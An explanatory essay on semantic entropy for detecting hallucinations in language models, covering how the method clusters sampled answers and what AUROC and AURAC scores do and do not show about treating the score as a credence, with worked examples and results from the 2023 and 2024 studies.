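# What AUROC scores for hallucination detection show about semantic entropy as a credence

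## What are semantic entropy and credence?

Semantic entropy is a number that estimates how unsure a language model is about the answer to a question. Language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, sometimes give fluent but false answers, called hallucinations. To compute semantic entropy, a researcher asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. If all the answers amount to "Paris", the number is zero, and it rises as the answers disagree. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, revised it.

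Credence is a much older idea, from philosophy and probability theory. It means a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is fairly sure it will rain tomorrow might have a credence of 0.8 in rain. Farquhar and colleagues take low semantic entropy to show that the model "is confident about the meaning" of its answer, and confidence that comes in degrees sounds a lot like credence. The usual evidence for semantic entropy is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. How far that evidence supports treating semantic entropy as a credence depends on how semantic entropy is calculated and what a credence has to be.

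### From tokens to answers

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one, often three or four characters long. To write an answer, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the example "Who directed Fight Club?", where the first draw may produce "David" and the second "Fincher".

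The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $s$ the string and $s_i$ its $i$-th token. If the model gives "David" probability 0.8 and then gives "Fincher" 0.95, the string "David Fincher" has probability 0.76. These products shrink quickly as strings get longer. Fifty tokens at 0.8 each give about 0.000014, even though the model was fairly sure of each token. Many researchers therefore use length normalisation, which replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities and gives the fifty-token string a value of 0.8. Farquhar and colleagues use it because it has worked in practice, but acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification.

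Another difficulty is that a model can word the same answer in different ways. An image classifier's labels exclude one another, but "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" compete for probability as strings even though they give the same answer. A model that switches between them is, as Kuhn and colleagues put it, not uncertain in any important sense. Naive entropy, the main token-level rival of semantic entropy, counts this switching as uncertainty because it treats each string as a separate outcome.

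Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ it equals $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. It is 0 when one outcome has all the probability. With $n$ possible outcomes, it reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when all of them are equally likely.

### The procedure

Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. At each step, they sample only from the fifty likeliest tokens, and of those only from as many as it takes to cover 90% of the probability. An answer that begins with a token outside that set is never sampled, so the ten answers come from a slightly truncated version of the model's distribution. They also draw a separate answer at temperature 0.1, which heavily favours the likeliest tokens, and mark that answer right or wrong.

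The next step is to sort the ten answers into semantic clusters. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true while the other was false. A second language model judges entailment in the context of the question. "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris". The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing cluster, adds it to a cluster if the two entail each other, and otherwise starts a new cluster.

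These judgements can be wrong, and some have no clear right answer. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that their entailment model agreed with the labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. Farquhar and colleagues report a subtler case, in which the model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the program put the answers in two clusters and semantic entropy was high. A person would probably have treated them as the same answer, given with different precision.

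The probability of a cluster is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of those sums:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect with invented numbers for a question about the capital of France. The model gives its three strings the same set of probabilities in both rows below, and only the meanings differ.

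| Strings, at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 | Cluster probabilities | Entropy over strings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris", "Rome", "London" | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| "Paris", "It's Paris", "London" | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The entropy of 0.94 is the sum of the three strings' contributions, 0.35, 0.37 and 0.23. Merging "Paris" and "It's Paris" into one outcome with probability 0.9 replaces the first two contributions with a single one of 0.09. London's 0.23 stays, so the total drops to 0.33. Entropy over strings is the same for both rows, although the first model splits most of its probability between two capitals and the second puts 0.9 on one.

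### Estimating it from ten samples

Nobody can list every string that a model might produce, so in practice researchers estimate semantic entropy from the sample, and there is more than one way to do this. The 2023 paper averages the negative logarithms of the cluster probabilities:

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

where $|C|$ is the number of clusters. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, object that an average of this kind is only legitimate if clusters can be drawn at random in proportion to their probability, whereas a language model lets one draw only strings. The Paris example makes the trouble concrete. Taken as printed, the formula gives the 0.9 cluster and the 0.1 cluster equal weight and returns 1.20. The correct value is 0.33, and two clusters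 cannot have an entropy above 0.69.

The *Nature* paper weights each cluster by its own probability, after dividing by the total:

$$SE(x) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} P(C_i \mid x) \ln P(C_i \mid x), \qquad P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{P(c_i \mid x)}{\sum_c P(c \mid x)}$$

The division is there because length normalisation can push the "probability" of a cluster above one. Suppose that "It's Paris" takes three tokens and the other two strings take one each. The geometric mean raises "It's Paris" from 0.4 to about 0.74, so the Paris cluster adds up to 1.24. Dividing by the new total of 1.34 gives 0.93 for Paris and 0.07 for London, compared with 0.9 and 0.1 at the start of the example, and the entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.27. The shift may hardly matter for ranking questions, but it matters more to anyone who wants to read 0.93 as the model's degree of confidence in Paris, since that figure depends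 partly on how many tokens a phrase takes.

Discrete semantic entropy avoids the issue by counting answers instead of using token probabilities. If nine of the ten answers mean Paris, the Paris cluster gets 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues devised this version for models whose makers hide the probabilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 at the time, and found that it performed about as well. Aichberger and colleagues also derive it as the proper estimator for plain sampling. However, its estimates are coarse, because ten samples can only give multiples of 0.1, and small clusters often go missing. If the model gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and London 0.1, ten independent draws will contain no London answer about 35% of the time, and the measured entropy will be zero.

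### What a credence is

Credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, whereas plain belief is something a person either has or lacks. Titelbaum's *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, the opening chapter of a textbook, illustrates the difference with a physicist who believes both that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She stakes her life on the brakes every day but would not stake it on fusion. Later she reads about new difficulties in reactor design and still believes that fusion is viable, but with less confidence. Saying only that she believes these claims leaves out the differences in her confidence, which credences capture.

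The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* presents credence as a basic psychological attitude that numbers between 0 and 1 can represent. The number measures the attitude and is not part of what the person believes. Someone can have credence 0.6 that an election will go a certain way without having any opinion about probabilities. Titelbaum compares this to a gas, which has a temperature even though its molecules don't carry numbers.

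Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" is the classic source for the view that a person's degrees of belief, or credences, show up most directly in the bets she will accept. On a simple version of that view, someone who will pay at most 55 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains has a credence of 0.55 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this is not quite right. A cautious person may refuse a bet at good odds because she cannot afford to lose. A voter who dreads a certain party may pay 20 dollars for a ticket worth 100 if it wins, as insurance against disappointment, while thinking its victory very unlikely. Ramsey's own remedy was to measure the stakes by how much the person values the outcomes, instead of in money. The encyclopedia concludes that bets measure credences but are not identical to them.

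Keeling and Street list repeated questioning as one of three techniques by which researchers try to infer a language model's credences. The other two are asking the model to state its confidence and looking at the probability it gives to the word "True" after a claim. If the model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, a researcher infers a credence of around 0.95 that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, the inferred credence in Fincher is 0.4. Discrete semantic entropy is calculated from these same proportions, called cluster probabilities. The technique measures a credence only if the model has one, and Keeling and Street think the evidence on whether models have credences is inconclusive.

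Token probabilities taken singly are a worse candidate. As *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical paper on whether norms of belief apply to such systems, points out, they attach to tokens and not to claims, and they estimate how likely a token is to come next in a text, which is a different matter from how strongly anyone believes something. The remedy proposed there is to ask the model "Is it the case that $p$?", add up the probabilities of every way of assenting ("yes", "yeah", "indeed"), do the same for every way of dissenting, and define

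$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

where $as$ is the total for assent and $ds$ the total for dissent. With 0.6 on assent, 0.2 on dissent and 0.2 on evasive replies, the credence is 0.75. The sum over wordings is the same move that turns string probabilities into cluster probabilities. The difference is that this method asks about one claim at a time, while semantic entropy starts from an open question and takes whatever claims the answers contain.

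### A checklist

We can assess a score such as semantic entropy against seven properties from the philosophical literature. Some are part of most definitions of credence, while others distinguish good credences from bad ones.

| Property | What it requires | Usual standing |
|---|---|---|
| About a proposition | The number attaches to a claim that can be true or false | Part of the definition |
| 0 to 1 scale | 1 means certainty that the claim is true, 0 certainty that it is false | Part of the definition of a numerical credence |
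| Orders propositions | A higher number means more confidence | Part of the definition, and shared with weaker notions |
| Calibrated | Of the claims held at 0.7, 70% are true | A virtue |
| Coherent | Credences in related claims obey the laws of probability | A virtue on most accounts |
| Responds to evidence | The number moves when relevant information arrives | Some response is often definitional, and the right response is a virtue |
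| Guides action | The number makes a difference to what its holder does | Divided in the same way |

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses. On the standard view, it is the set of possible situations in which the sentence is true, so two sentences that entail each other express the same proposition. Semantic entropy also uses two-way entailment to group answers into clusters. A semantic cluster is therefore a fair stand-in for a proposition, at least where the entailment judgements are sound, and its probability attaches to the kind of thing a credence is about.

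Semantic entropy over ten samples runs from 0 to about 2.30, and high values mean doubt. Reversing and rescaling it gives a score from 0 to 1, but the ends of that scale will not mean what they mean for a credence. A credence of 0.1 in a claim is close to disbelief, since it leaves 0.9 for the claim's negation. In a rival tradition that goes back to Francis Bacon, zero means only a lack of support and implies no view about the negation.

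Order is the weakest of the numerical properties, and a person's confidence can have it without the others. She may be more confident of one thing than another without there being any fact about how much more. Sometimes an order is not enough to act on. Titelbaum imagines a job candidate who must answer one university's offer before hearing from a second university that she prefers. A friend at the second university tells her that she is more likely to get the job than her only competitor. Before turning down the first offer, she would want to know whether the odds are 51 to 49 or 90 to 10, but the order is the same in both cases.

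Good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for having credences. An overconfident person who is 90% sure of each of a hundred things and right about sixty of them still has those credences, which is why her record is a fault. Keeling and Street cite the worry among researchers that a model could produce calibrated numbers by imitating a calibrated person, in which case the numbers would not be evidence of the model's own confidence.

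Coherence requires, among other things, that a person's credences in a claim and in its negation add up to one. The traditional argument for it uses bets. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for another that pays one dollar if it doesn't. She spends 1.20 dollars and collects one dollar whatever the weather. Philosophers dispute whether this shows a defect in her beliefs or only in her betting, and Titelbaum finds none of the three best-known arguments for the probability laws convincing. Nearly all philosophers treat coherence as a standard that people should meet but often don't. A minority hold that an attitude has to meet some such standards to count as belief at all. Cluster probabilities for a single question add up to one by construction, but nothing guarantees coherence across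 questions. A model could name Fincher in 95 trials out of 100 and still answer "no" half the time when asked whether Fincher directed the film.

Credence is connected to both evidence and action, and each connection has a loose and a strict form. In the loose form, a state that no information could change, or that made no difference to what its holder did, would hardly count as a belief. Titelbaum's physicist illustrates both connections. The strict forms are norms, which people break while still having credences. A reasoner who becomes certain of $A$ should change her credence in $B$ to her old credence in $B$ given $A$, which is $\Pr(A \cap B)/\Pr(A)$. If she gave 0.4 to wind and 0.3 to wind and rain together, then on learning that it is windy she should give 0.75 to rain. She should also choose the action with the best expected result given her credences.

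Applying the loose form of the action test to semantic entropy requires asking whose action the number guides. Farquhar and colleagues propose that a system withhold answers when semantic entropy is high, which would affect the system's behaviour. But an outside program draws the samples, sorts them and computes the number, and the model that wrote the ten answers never receives it.

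## What does an AUROC score measure?

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Radar engineers developed the curve during the Second World War to detect enemy objects, and it later spread to medicine, weather forecasting and machine learning. In work on language models, the curve describes a system that answers some questions and refuses others.

A system that answers some questions and refuses others needs a score for each question and a threshold. If the score is semantic entropy, the system answers when the entropy is at or below the threshold and refuses otherwise. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of all correct answers that the system lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of all wrong answers that it lets through. With a very low threshold both rates are 0, and with a very high one both are 1. The ROC curve plots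 recall against the false-positive rate for every threshold in between.

The area under the curve is 1 if some threshold lets through every correct answer and no wrong one. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the two rates rise together, the curve runs along the diagonal and the area is 0.5.

### Six questions

Suppose a researcher asks a model six questions, draws ten samples for each, and marks the model's answer to each question right or wrong. The invented results below give the size of each semantic cluster, the discrete semantic entropy and the top-cluster probability, which is the share of samples in the largest cluster.

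| Question | Cluster sizes | Answer | Semantic entropy | Top-cluster probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 10 | correct | 0 | 1.0 |
| Q2 | 9, 1 | correct | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| Q3 | 5, 5 | correct | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Q4 | 9, 1 | wrong | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| Q5 | 6, 3, 1 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| Q6 | 4, 3, 3 | wrong | 1.09 | 0.4 |

As the threshold on semantic entropy rises, it lets questions through in order of increasing entropy. Q2 and Q4 have the same entropy, so they come through together. The last column gives precision, the share of the answers let through that are correct.

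| Threshold | Answered | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Q1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.33 | Q1, Q2, Q4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.69 | Q1 to Q4 | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 0.90 | Q1 to Q5 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| 1.09 | all six | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Between false-positive rates of 0 and 1/3, the curve rises from a recall of 1/3 to 2/3, so its average height is 1/2 and the area under it is 1/6. From 1/3 to 1, its height is 1, which adds an area of 2/3. The AUROC is the total, 5/6, or about 0.83.

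Comparing answers in pairs gives the same number. Pairing each of the three correct answers with each of the three wrong ones makes nine pairs. A pair scores one point if the correct answer has the lower entropy and half a point if the two are equal. Q1 has lower entropy than all three wrong answers, so it gets 3 points. Q2 ties with Q4 and has lower entropy than Q5 and Q6, so it gets 2.5. Q3 has higher entropy than Q4 but lower entropy than Q5 and Q6, so it gets 2. The total is 7.5 points out of 9, or 0.83.

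The two calculations always agree. If the answers come through one at a time from the most certain to the least, each wrong answer moves the curve one step to the right, and the height of the curve at that step is the share of correct answers that have already come through. The area is therefore the average, over all the wrong answers, of the share of correct answers that the score ranks as more certain. A tie produces a sloping stretch of curve, which is worth half a point. With $u_i$ for the uncertainty score of a correct answer, $u_j$ for that of a wrong one, and $n_c$ and $n_w$ for the numbers of correct and wrong answers,

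$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_c\, n_w} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} \left( \mathbf{1}[u_i < u_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[u_i = u_j] \right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues give this interpretation too. They take the wrong answer as the thing to detect, whereas Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, take the correct one. It makes no difference to the result, because every pair still contains one correct and one wrong answer.

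Ties are common when there are only ten samples. Ten answers can fall into clusters in 42 patterns, and three pairs of patterns have the same entropy (6-2-1-1 and 4-3-3 both give 1.09), so discrete semantic entropy can take only 39 different values. Every question on which all ten samples agree gets a score of zero. Among those questions, the score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, so each pair of one right and one wrong answer counts as half a point.

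### Rescaling the scores

The formula for AUROC uses the scores only in the comparisons $u_i < u_j$ and $u_i = u_j$. If $h$ is any strictly increasing function, meaning one that always turns a larger number into a larger number, then $u_i < u_j$ exactly when $h(u_i) < h(u_j)$, and $u_i = u_j$ exactly when $h(u_i) = h(u_j)$. Replacing every score $u$ with $h(u)$ therefore changes no term of the sum, so AUROC stays the same.

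The top-cluster probabilities in the example measure confidence, so a pair now counts as a point when the correct answer has the higher number. The total is 6.5 points out of 9, an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The difference comes from a single pair, Q3 and Q5, which the two scores put in opposite orders because entropy also depends on how the samples outside the largest cluster are spread.

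Squaring the six probabilities gives 1.0, 0.81 and 0.25 for the correct answers and 0.81, 0.36 and 0.16 for the wrong ones. Every pair keeps its order, so AUROC is still 0.72. The average confidence, which also happened to be 0.72, falls to 0.57. The model was right on half of the questions, so squaring removes most of its overconfidence without changing its AUROC. AUROC would also stay at 0.72 if each probability $p$ were replaced with $0.99 + 0.01p$, which would raise the average confidence to 0.997, or divided by 100, which would lower it to 0.007.

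The function has to be strictly increasing, because rounding creates ties, which can destroy information about order. If a researcher rounded every top-cluster probability of 0.6 or more to 1 and every lower one to 0, two of the three correct answers and two of the three wrong ones would get a 1, and AUROC would drop to 0.5.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, treat ranking performance and calibration as separate dimensions of a confidence score, and list AUROC under ranking. The two are easy to confuse. Xia and colleagues say that their evaluation is mainly about telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a score computed from the average log-probability of an answer's tokens ranked answers about as well as random guessing. P(True), the probability that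 the model gives to "True" when asked about its own answer, did much better. From these rankings, Xia and colleagues conclude that the token probabilities are not well calibrated and that P(True) is.

The conclusion about token probabilities is defensible, because a calibrated score that varies at all must rank answers better than chance. For example, answers given 0.8 would be right more often than answers given 0.6. The conclusion about P(True) does not follow. Squaring every P(True) value would leave both curves that Xia and colleagues plot unchanged, but P(True) and its square cannot both be calibrated unless every value is 0 or 1.

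### Accuracy, precision and thresholds

The axes of the ROC curve are recall and the false-positive rate, and each is a share of just one kind of answer. Precision is calculated from both kinds, so it depends on how many there are of each. Farquhar and colleagues' statement that AUROC "captures both precision and recall" is therefore loose.

Suppose the test contains nine questions like each of Q1, Q2 and Q3, but only one each of Q4, Q5 and Q6. The model's accuracy is now 0.9. Every pair from the original example occurs nine times, so AUROC is 67.5/81, which is still 0.83. At a threshold of 0.33, recall is still 2/3 and the false-positive rate is still 1/3, but precision has risen from 0.67 to 0.95, because 18 of the 19 answers let through are correct. If the test instead contains nine questions like each of Q4, Q5 and Q6 and only one each of Q1, Q2 and Q3, accuracy is 0.1 and precision at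 the same threshold is 2/11, or 0.18, but AUROC is again 0.83. Someone who knows only the AUROC therefore cannot tell whether the answers that get past the filter are mostly right or mostly wrong.

This independence holds only if the distribution of scores stays the same among correct answers and among wrong answers. A harder set of questions or a better model will usually change these distributions as well as the proportion of correct answers, and AUROC can then move in either direction. The estimate is also noisy when accuracy is very high or very low. Xia and colleagues used about 1,000 SciQ questions, and their model answered about 95% of them correctly, which leaves around 50 wrong answers. Moving one wrong answer from the least certain place in the ranking to the most certain would lower AUROC by 0.02.

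AUROC also doesn't set a threshold, although anyone who deploys a filter has to choose one. Two scores with the same AUROC can work well at different thresholds. Suppose score X ranks six answers, from most to least certain, as right, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, and score Y ranks them as right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong. Both have an AUROC of 7/9. A system that answers only the two questions it is most certain of gets both right with score X and one right with score Y. If it answers four, it gets two right with score X and three with score Y. A hospital that can tolerate very few wrong answers would care only about the far left of the ROC curve, but AUROC measures the area under the whole curve.

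Real curves differ in this way too. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Xia and colleagues found that the 20% of answers with the lowest semantic entropy were all correct. This is visible in the curve, which rises straight up from the bottom left corner, but not in the area alone.

### Accuracy after refusals

Farquhar and colleagues also report AURAC, which is closer to what a user of such a system would experience. Rejection accuracy is the model's accuracy on the most certain $X$% of questions when it refuses to answer the rest. AURAC is the area under the curve of rejection accuracy across all values of $X$.

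In the six-question example, suppose a system uses semantic entropy to choose which questions to answer. If it answers only one, its accuracy is 1. If it answers two, its expected accuracy is 0.75, because Q2 and Q4 tie for second place and only Q2 is correct. For three, four, five and six questions, its accuracy is 0.67, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50. The average of these six accuracies, a simple version of AURAC, is 0.71. With nine copies of each correctly answered question, the average rises to 0.97, but AUROC stays at 0.83.

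Most of that increase comes from the model's accuracy and not from the score. A useless score refuses questions at random, so accuracy stays the same however many it refuses, and AURAC equals the model's overall accuracy, $a$. A perfect score refuses all the wrong answers first. Accuracy is then 1 as long as the system answers no more than a share $a$ of the questions, and $a/x$ when it answers a larger share $x$. The area is

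$$a + \int_a^1 \frac{a}{x}\, dx = a(1 - \ln a)$$

for a large set of questions. A model with an accuracy of 0.5 can therefore have an AURAC between 0.50 for a useless score and 0.85 for a perfect one. For an accuracy of 0.95 the range is 0.95 to 0.999. This explains a result that Xia and colleagues report for SciQ, where most methods had similar areas under the accuracy curve. The only way to do much worse was to rank worse than chance in the part of the curve that matters. With the score based on average token probabilities, accuracy fell as soon as the system began to refuse questions.

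Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that AURAC is more sensitive than AUROC to the model's accuracy. They also say that it should increase towards 1 as the uncertainty method improves, but by its formula it can reach 1 only if the model makes no mistakes. Comparing methods by AURAC makes sense for one model on one set of questions, but much less sense across models. Like AUROC, AURAC uses the scores only to sort the questions, so squaring them or dividing them by 100 would not change it.

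### Comparative confidence

Of the seven properties of a credence on the checklist, AUROC tests only order, and only across questions. It uses one marked answer from each question, so it never compares "Paris" with "Rome" as answers to the same question. Squaring the scores leaves AUROC at 0.72, but it changes their calibration and destroys their coherence. The two halves of Q3, at 0.5 and 0.5, become 0.25 and 0.25, which no longer add up to one. The scores can be on any scale, and they don't have to be about a proposition, since the number of letters in each question also has an AUROC. Testing whether a score responds to evidence or guides action would require an experiment that varies the evidence or bases a decision on the score, but AUROC needs only one fixed number per question.

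Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, calls opinions of the form "X is at least as likely as Y", which only put propositions in order, comparative beliefs. Other authors speak of comparative confidence. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, two founders of the modern theory of subjective probability, explained these opinions through choices. On their view, being more confident of X than of Y is, roughly, preferring a dollar bet on X to a dollar bet on Y. Richard Jeffrey and James Joyce take them to be judgements in their own right, which help to explain such preferences.

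A person's comparative beliefs can have gaps. For example, Konek has no opinion on whether copper is more likely to cost over £2 a pound in 2025 than nickel is to cost over £3, and does not think the two outcomes equally likely either. Semantic entropy leaves no such gaps, because it gives every question a number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

Several philosophers think that comparative beliefs are more basic than credences, and that a credence is a numerical summary of many comparisons. If so, a test of order is a test of what credences consist of. AUROC even turns out to be closely related to a measure that philosophers have proposed for the accuracy of comparative confidence. Branden Fitelson and David McCarthy devised the measure, and Raidl and Spohn (2020), in *An Accuracy Argument in Favor of Ranking Theory*, set it out and criticise it. Ranking a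 false claim above a true one incurs a penalty of 2, and treating a true claim and a false one as equal incurs a penalty of 1. All other comparisons are free, including any ranking of two truths or two falsehoods. For a set of marked answers this gives

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{\text{total penalty}}{2\, n_c\, n_w}$$

In the six-question example, semantic entropy ranks the wrong answer to Q4 above the correct answer to Q3, for a penalty of 2, and ties Q4 with Q2, for a penalty of 1. The penalties total 3 out of a possible 18, so the AUROC is again 1 − 3/18, or about 0.83.

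The penalty of 2 follows from Fitelson and McCarthy's requirement that someone who has probabilities should expect the lowest penalty from the order that matches them. Suppose she gives probability $a$ to X being true and Y false, and $b$ to Y being true and X false, so that she is more confident of X when $a$ is greater than $b$. Let $y$ be the penalty for ranking a falsehood above a truth. If she ranks X above Y, she expects a penalty of $yb$. If she calls them equal, she expects $a + b$. Ranking X higher has to be at least as good whenever $a$ exceeds $b$, even by a tiny amount, so $y$ cannot be more than 2. Calling them equal has to be at least as good when $a$ equals $b$, so $y$ cannot be less than 2. The half point for a tie in AUROC corresponds to the same choice.

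Raidl and Spohn object that this requirement already favours probability. They propose a measure that also rewards correct comparisons. The orders that satisfy it are exactly those of ranking theory, a rival account in which degrees of belief are whole numbers and a person believes "A and B" only as firmly as whichever of the two she believes less firmly. They claim only that accuracy alone cannot settle which kind of number degrees of belief should be, not that their measure is better. Similarly, a good ordering of a model's answers is compatible with more than one account of what underlies it.

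An AUROC test also leaves out nearly all the comparisons that would tie an order to particular numbers. In one of Konek's examples, a car is behind one of three doors, and you are more confident that it is behind door a than door b, and more confident of b than of c. Credences of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 fit this order, but so do 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03. Comparing combinations of claims narrows the choice, for example by asking whether the car is more likely to be behind a than behind one of the other two doors.

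A ranking by confidence can also be incoherent when it includes combinations of claims. De Finetti's rules for comparative probability require anyone who is more confident of a than of b to be more confident of "a or c" than of "b or c", if c is incompatible with both. He conjectured that any order that obeys his rules matches some set of probabilities, but in 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted this with an order over the combinations of five possibilities. None of these requirements applies if the questions in a test are logically unrelated, as most trivia questions are. Any ranking of six unrelated claims matches some set of probabilities, so it cannot be incoherent.

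The probabilities given to answers to a single question can be incoherent. Raidl and Spohn regard it as indispensable that if one claim entails another, the entailed claim is at least as credible. Farquhar and colleagues print three sampled answers to the BSkyB question. Two give the full date and one gives only the year, so the full date has a cluster probability of 2/3 and the year 1/3. As credences, these numbers break the rule, because the full date entails the year. AUROC does not detect this, because it compares the marked answer to this question with the marked answers to others, not the two dates with each other. A score could break the rule in this way on every question and still have an AUROC of 1.

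## What did the original experiments show, and why did they use AUROC?

The two papers that established semantic entropy gave each question one score and graded one answer to it, which is all the data needed to calculate AUROC. They used different models, graders and entropy formulas.

### The 2023 study

Kuhn and colleagues used four sizes of OPT, a family of models Meta released in 2022, without further training. The sizes ranged from 2.7 billion to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On CoQA, the models answered about 8,000 questions with the relevant passage in front of them. On TriviaQA, they answered 8,000 questions from memory, after a prompt with ten solved examples. For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers to compute the scores and generated one more to be marked correct or incorrect.

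An answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap, was above 0.3 against the reference answer. ROUGE-L compares the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in two texts with the lengths of the texts. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. The answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 in the usual version of the measure, because five of its six words have no match, so it would count as wrong. By this rule, the largest model answered 82.3% of the CoQA questions and 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions correctly.

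| Results for the 30-billion-parameter model | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of meanings in ten samples, correct answers | 1.27 | 1.89 |
| Average number of meanings in ten samples, wrong answers | 1.77 | 3.89 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| AUROC of the number of meanings | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The last row is the AUROC of a crude score that only counts the semantic clusters, so ten answers split nine to one score the same as ten split five to five. This count gets 0.79 on TriviaQA, against 0.83 for semantic entropy, and 0.66 on CoQA, against 0.77. So the cluster probabilities, the part of the method that resembles a credence, added little on TriviaQA and a fair amount on CoQA. Length-normalised entropy over strings came closer to semantic entropy, with 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on CoQA.

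Kuhn and colleagues also tried several sampling temperatures. Higher temperatures give more varied but less accurate answers. A temperature of 0.5 produced the highest AUROC for both semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy. At 1.5, many CoQA answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and the entailment model's accuracy dropped from over 92% to 61%.

The temperature of 0.5 matters if the cluster probabilities are meant to be credences. It squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so three one-word answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. AUROC can show which temperature gives a better ranking of questions, but not whether 0.6 or 0.78 is the model's confidence in the first answer.

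The 2023 figures may also be too low. In a blog post about the later paper, Farquhar and colleagues say that token-handling bugs had made the earlier results "much worse than they would have been otherwise". They give no corrected figures there.

### The 2024 study

For the *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues tested six models trained to follow instructions: LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (biomedical questions), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (elementary arithmetic problems). They also ran a smaller test on biographies that GPT-4 wrote.

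The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", so Farquhar and colleagues could no longer mark answers by word overlap with a short reference answer. Instead, they gave GPT-4 the question, the reference answer and the model's low-temperature answer, and asked whether the two answers meant the same, yes or no. They drew the ten samples at temperature 1 this time, and report that the method was not very sensitive to such settings. They also replaced the 2023 entropy formula with the one that weights each cluster by its probability, because the new formula gave much better results.

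Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the results were as follows.

| Score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

The P(True) prompt included the model's own ten answers, presented as "brainstormed" ideas, and up to 20 solved examples. The model then judged whether its main answer was true. Embedding regression trains a small classifier on 400 marked questions to predict correctness from the model's internal state. Semantic entropy uses no marked examples. Its average AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the three model families and all sizes.

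Farquhar and colleagues gave no standard errors for these averages, arguing that the spread of results depends more on the choice of models and datasets than on the method, and that consistent rankings across datasets are better evidence. That is reasonable, but a reader can still estimate the error that comes from having only 400 questions. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.79, the usual approximation gives a standard error of about 0.02. Averaging over five datasets reduces it to about 0.01, even if the six models' errors are perfectly correlated. The gap of 0.10 between semantic entropy and naive entropy is far too large to be due to chance in which questions were drawn. Testing the same models on more questions would not show whether the gap holds for other models.

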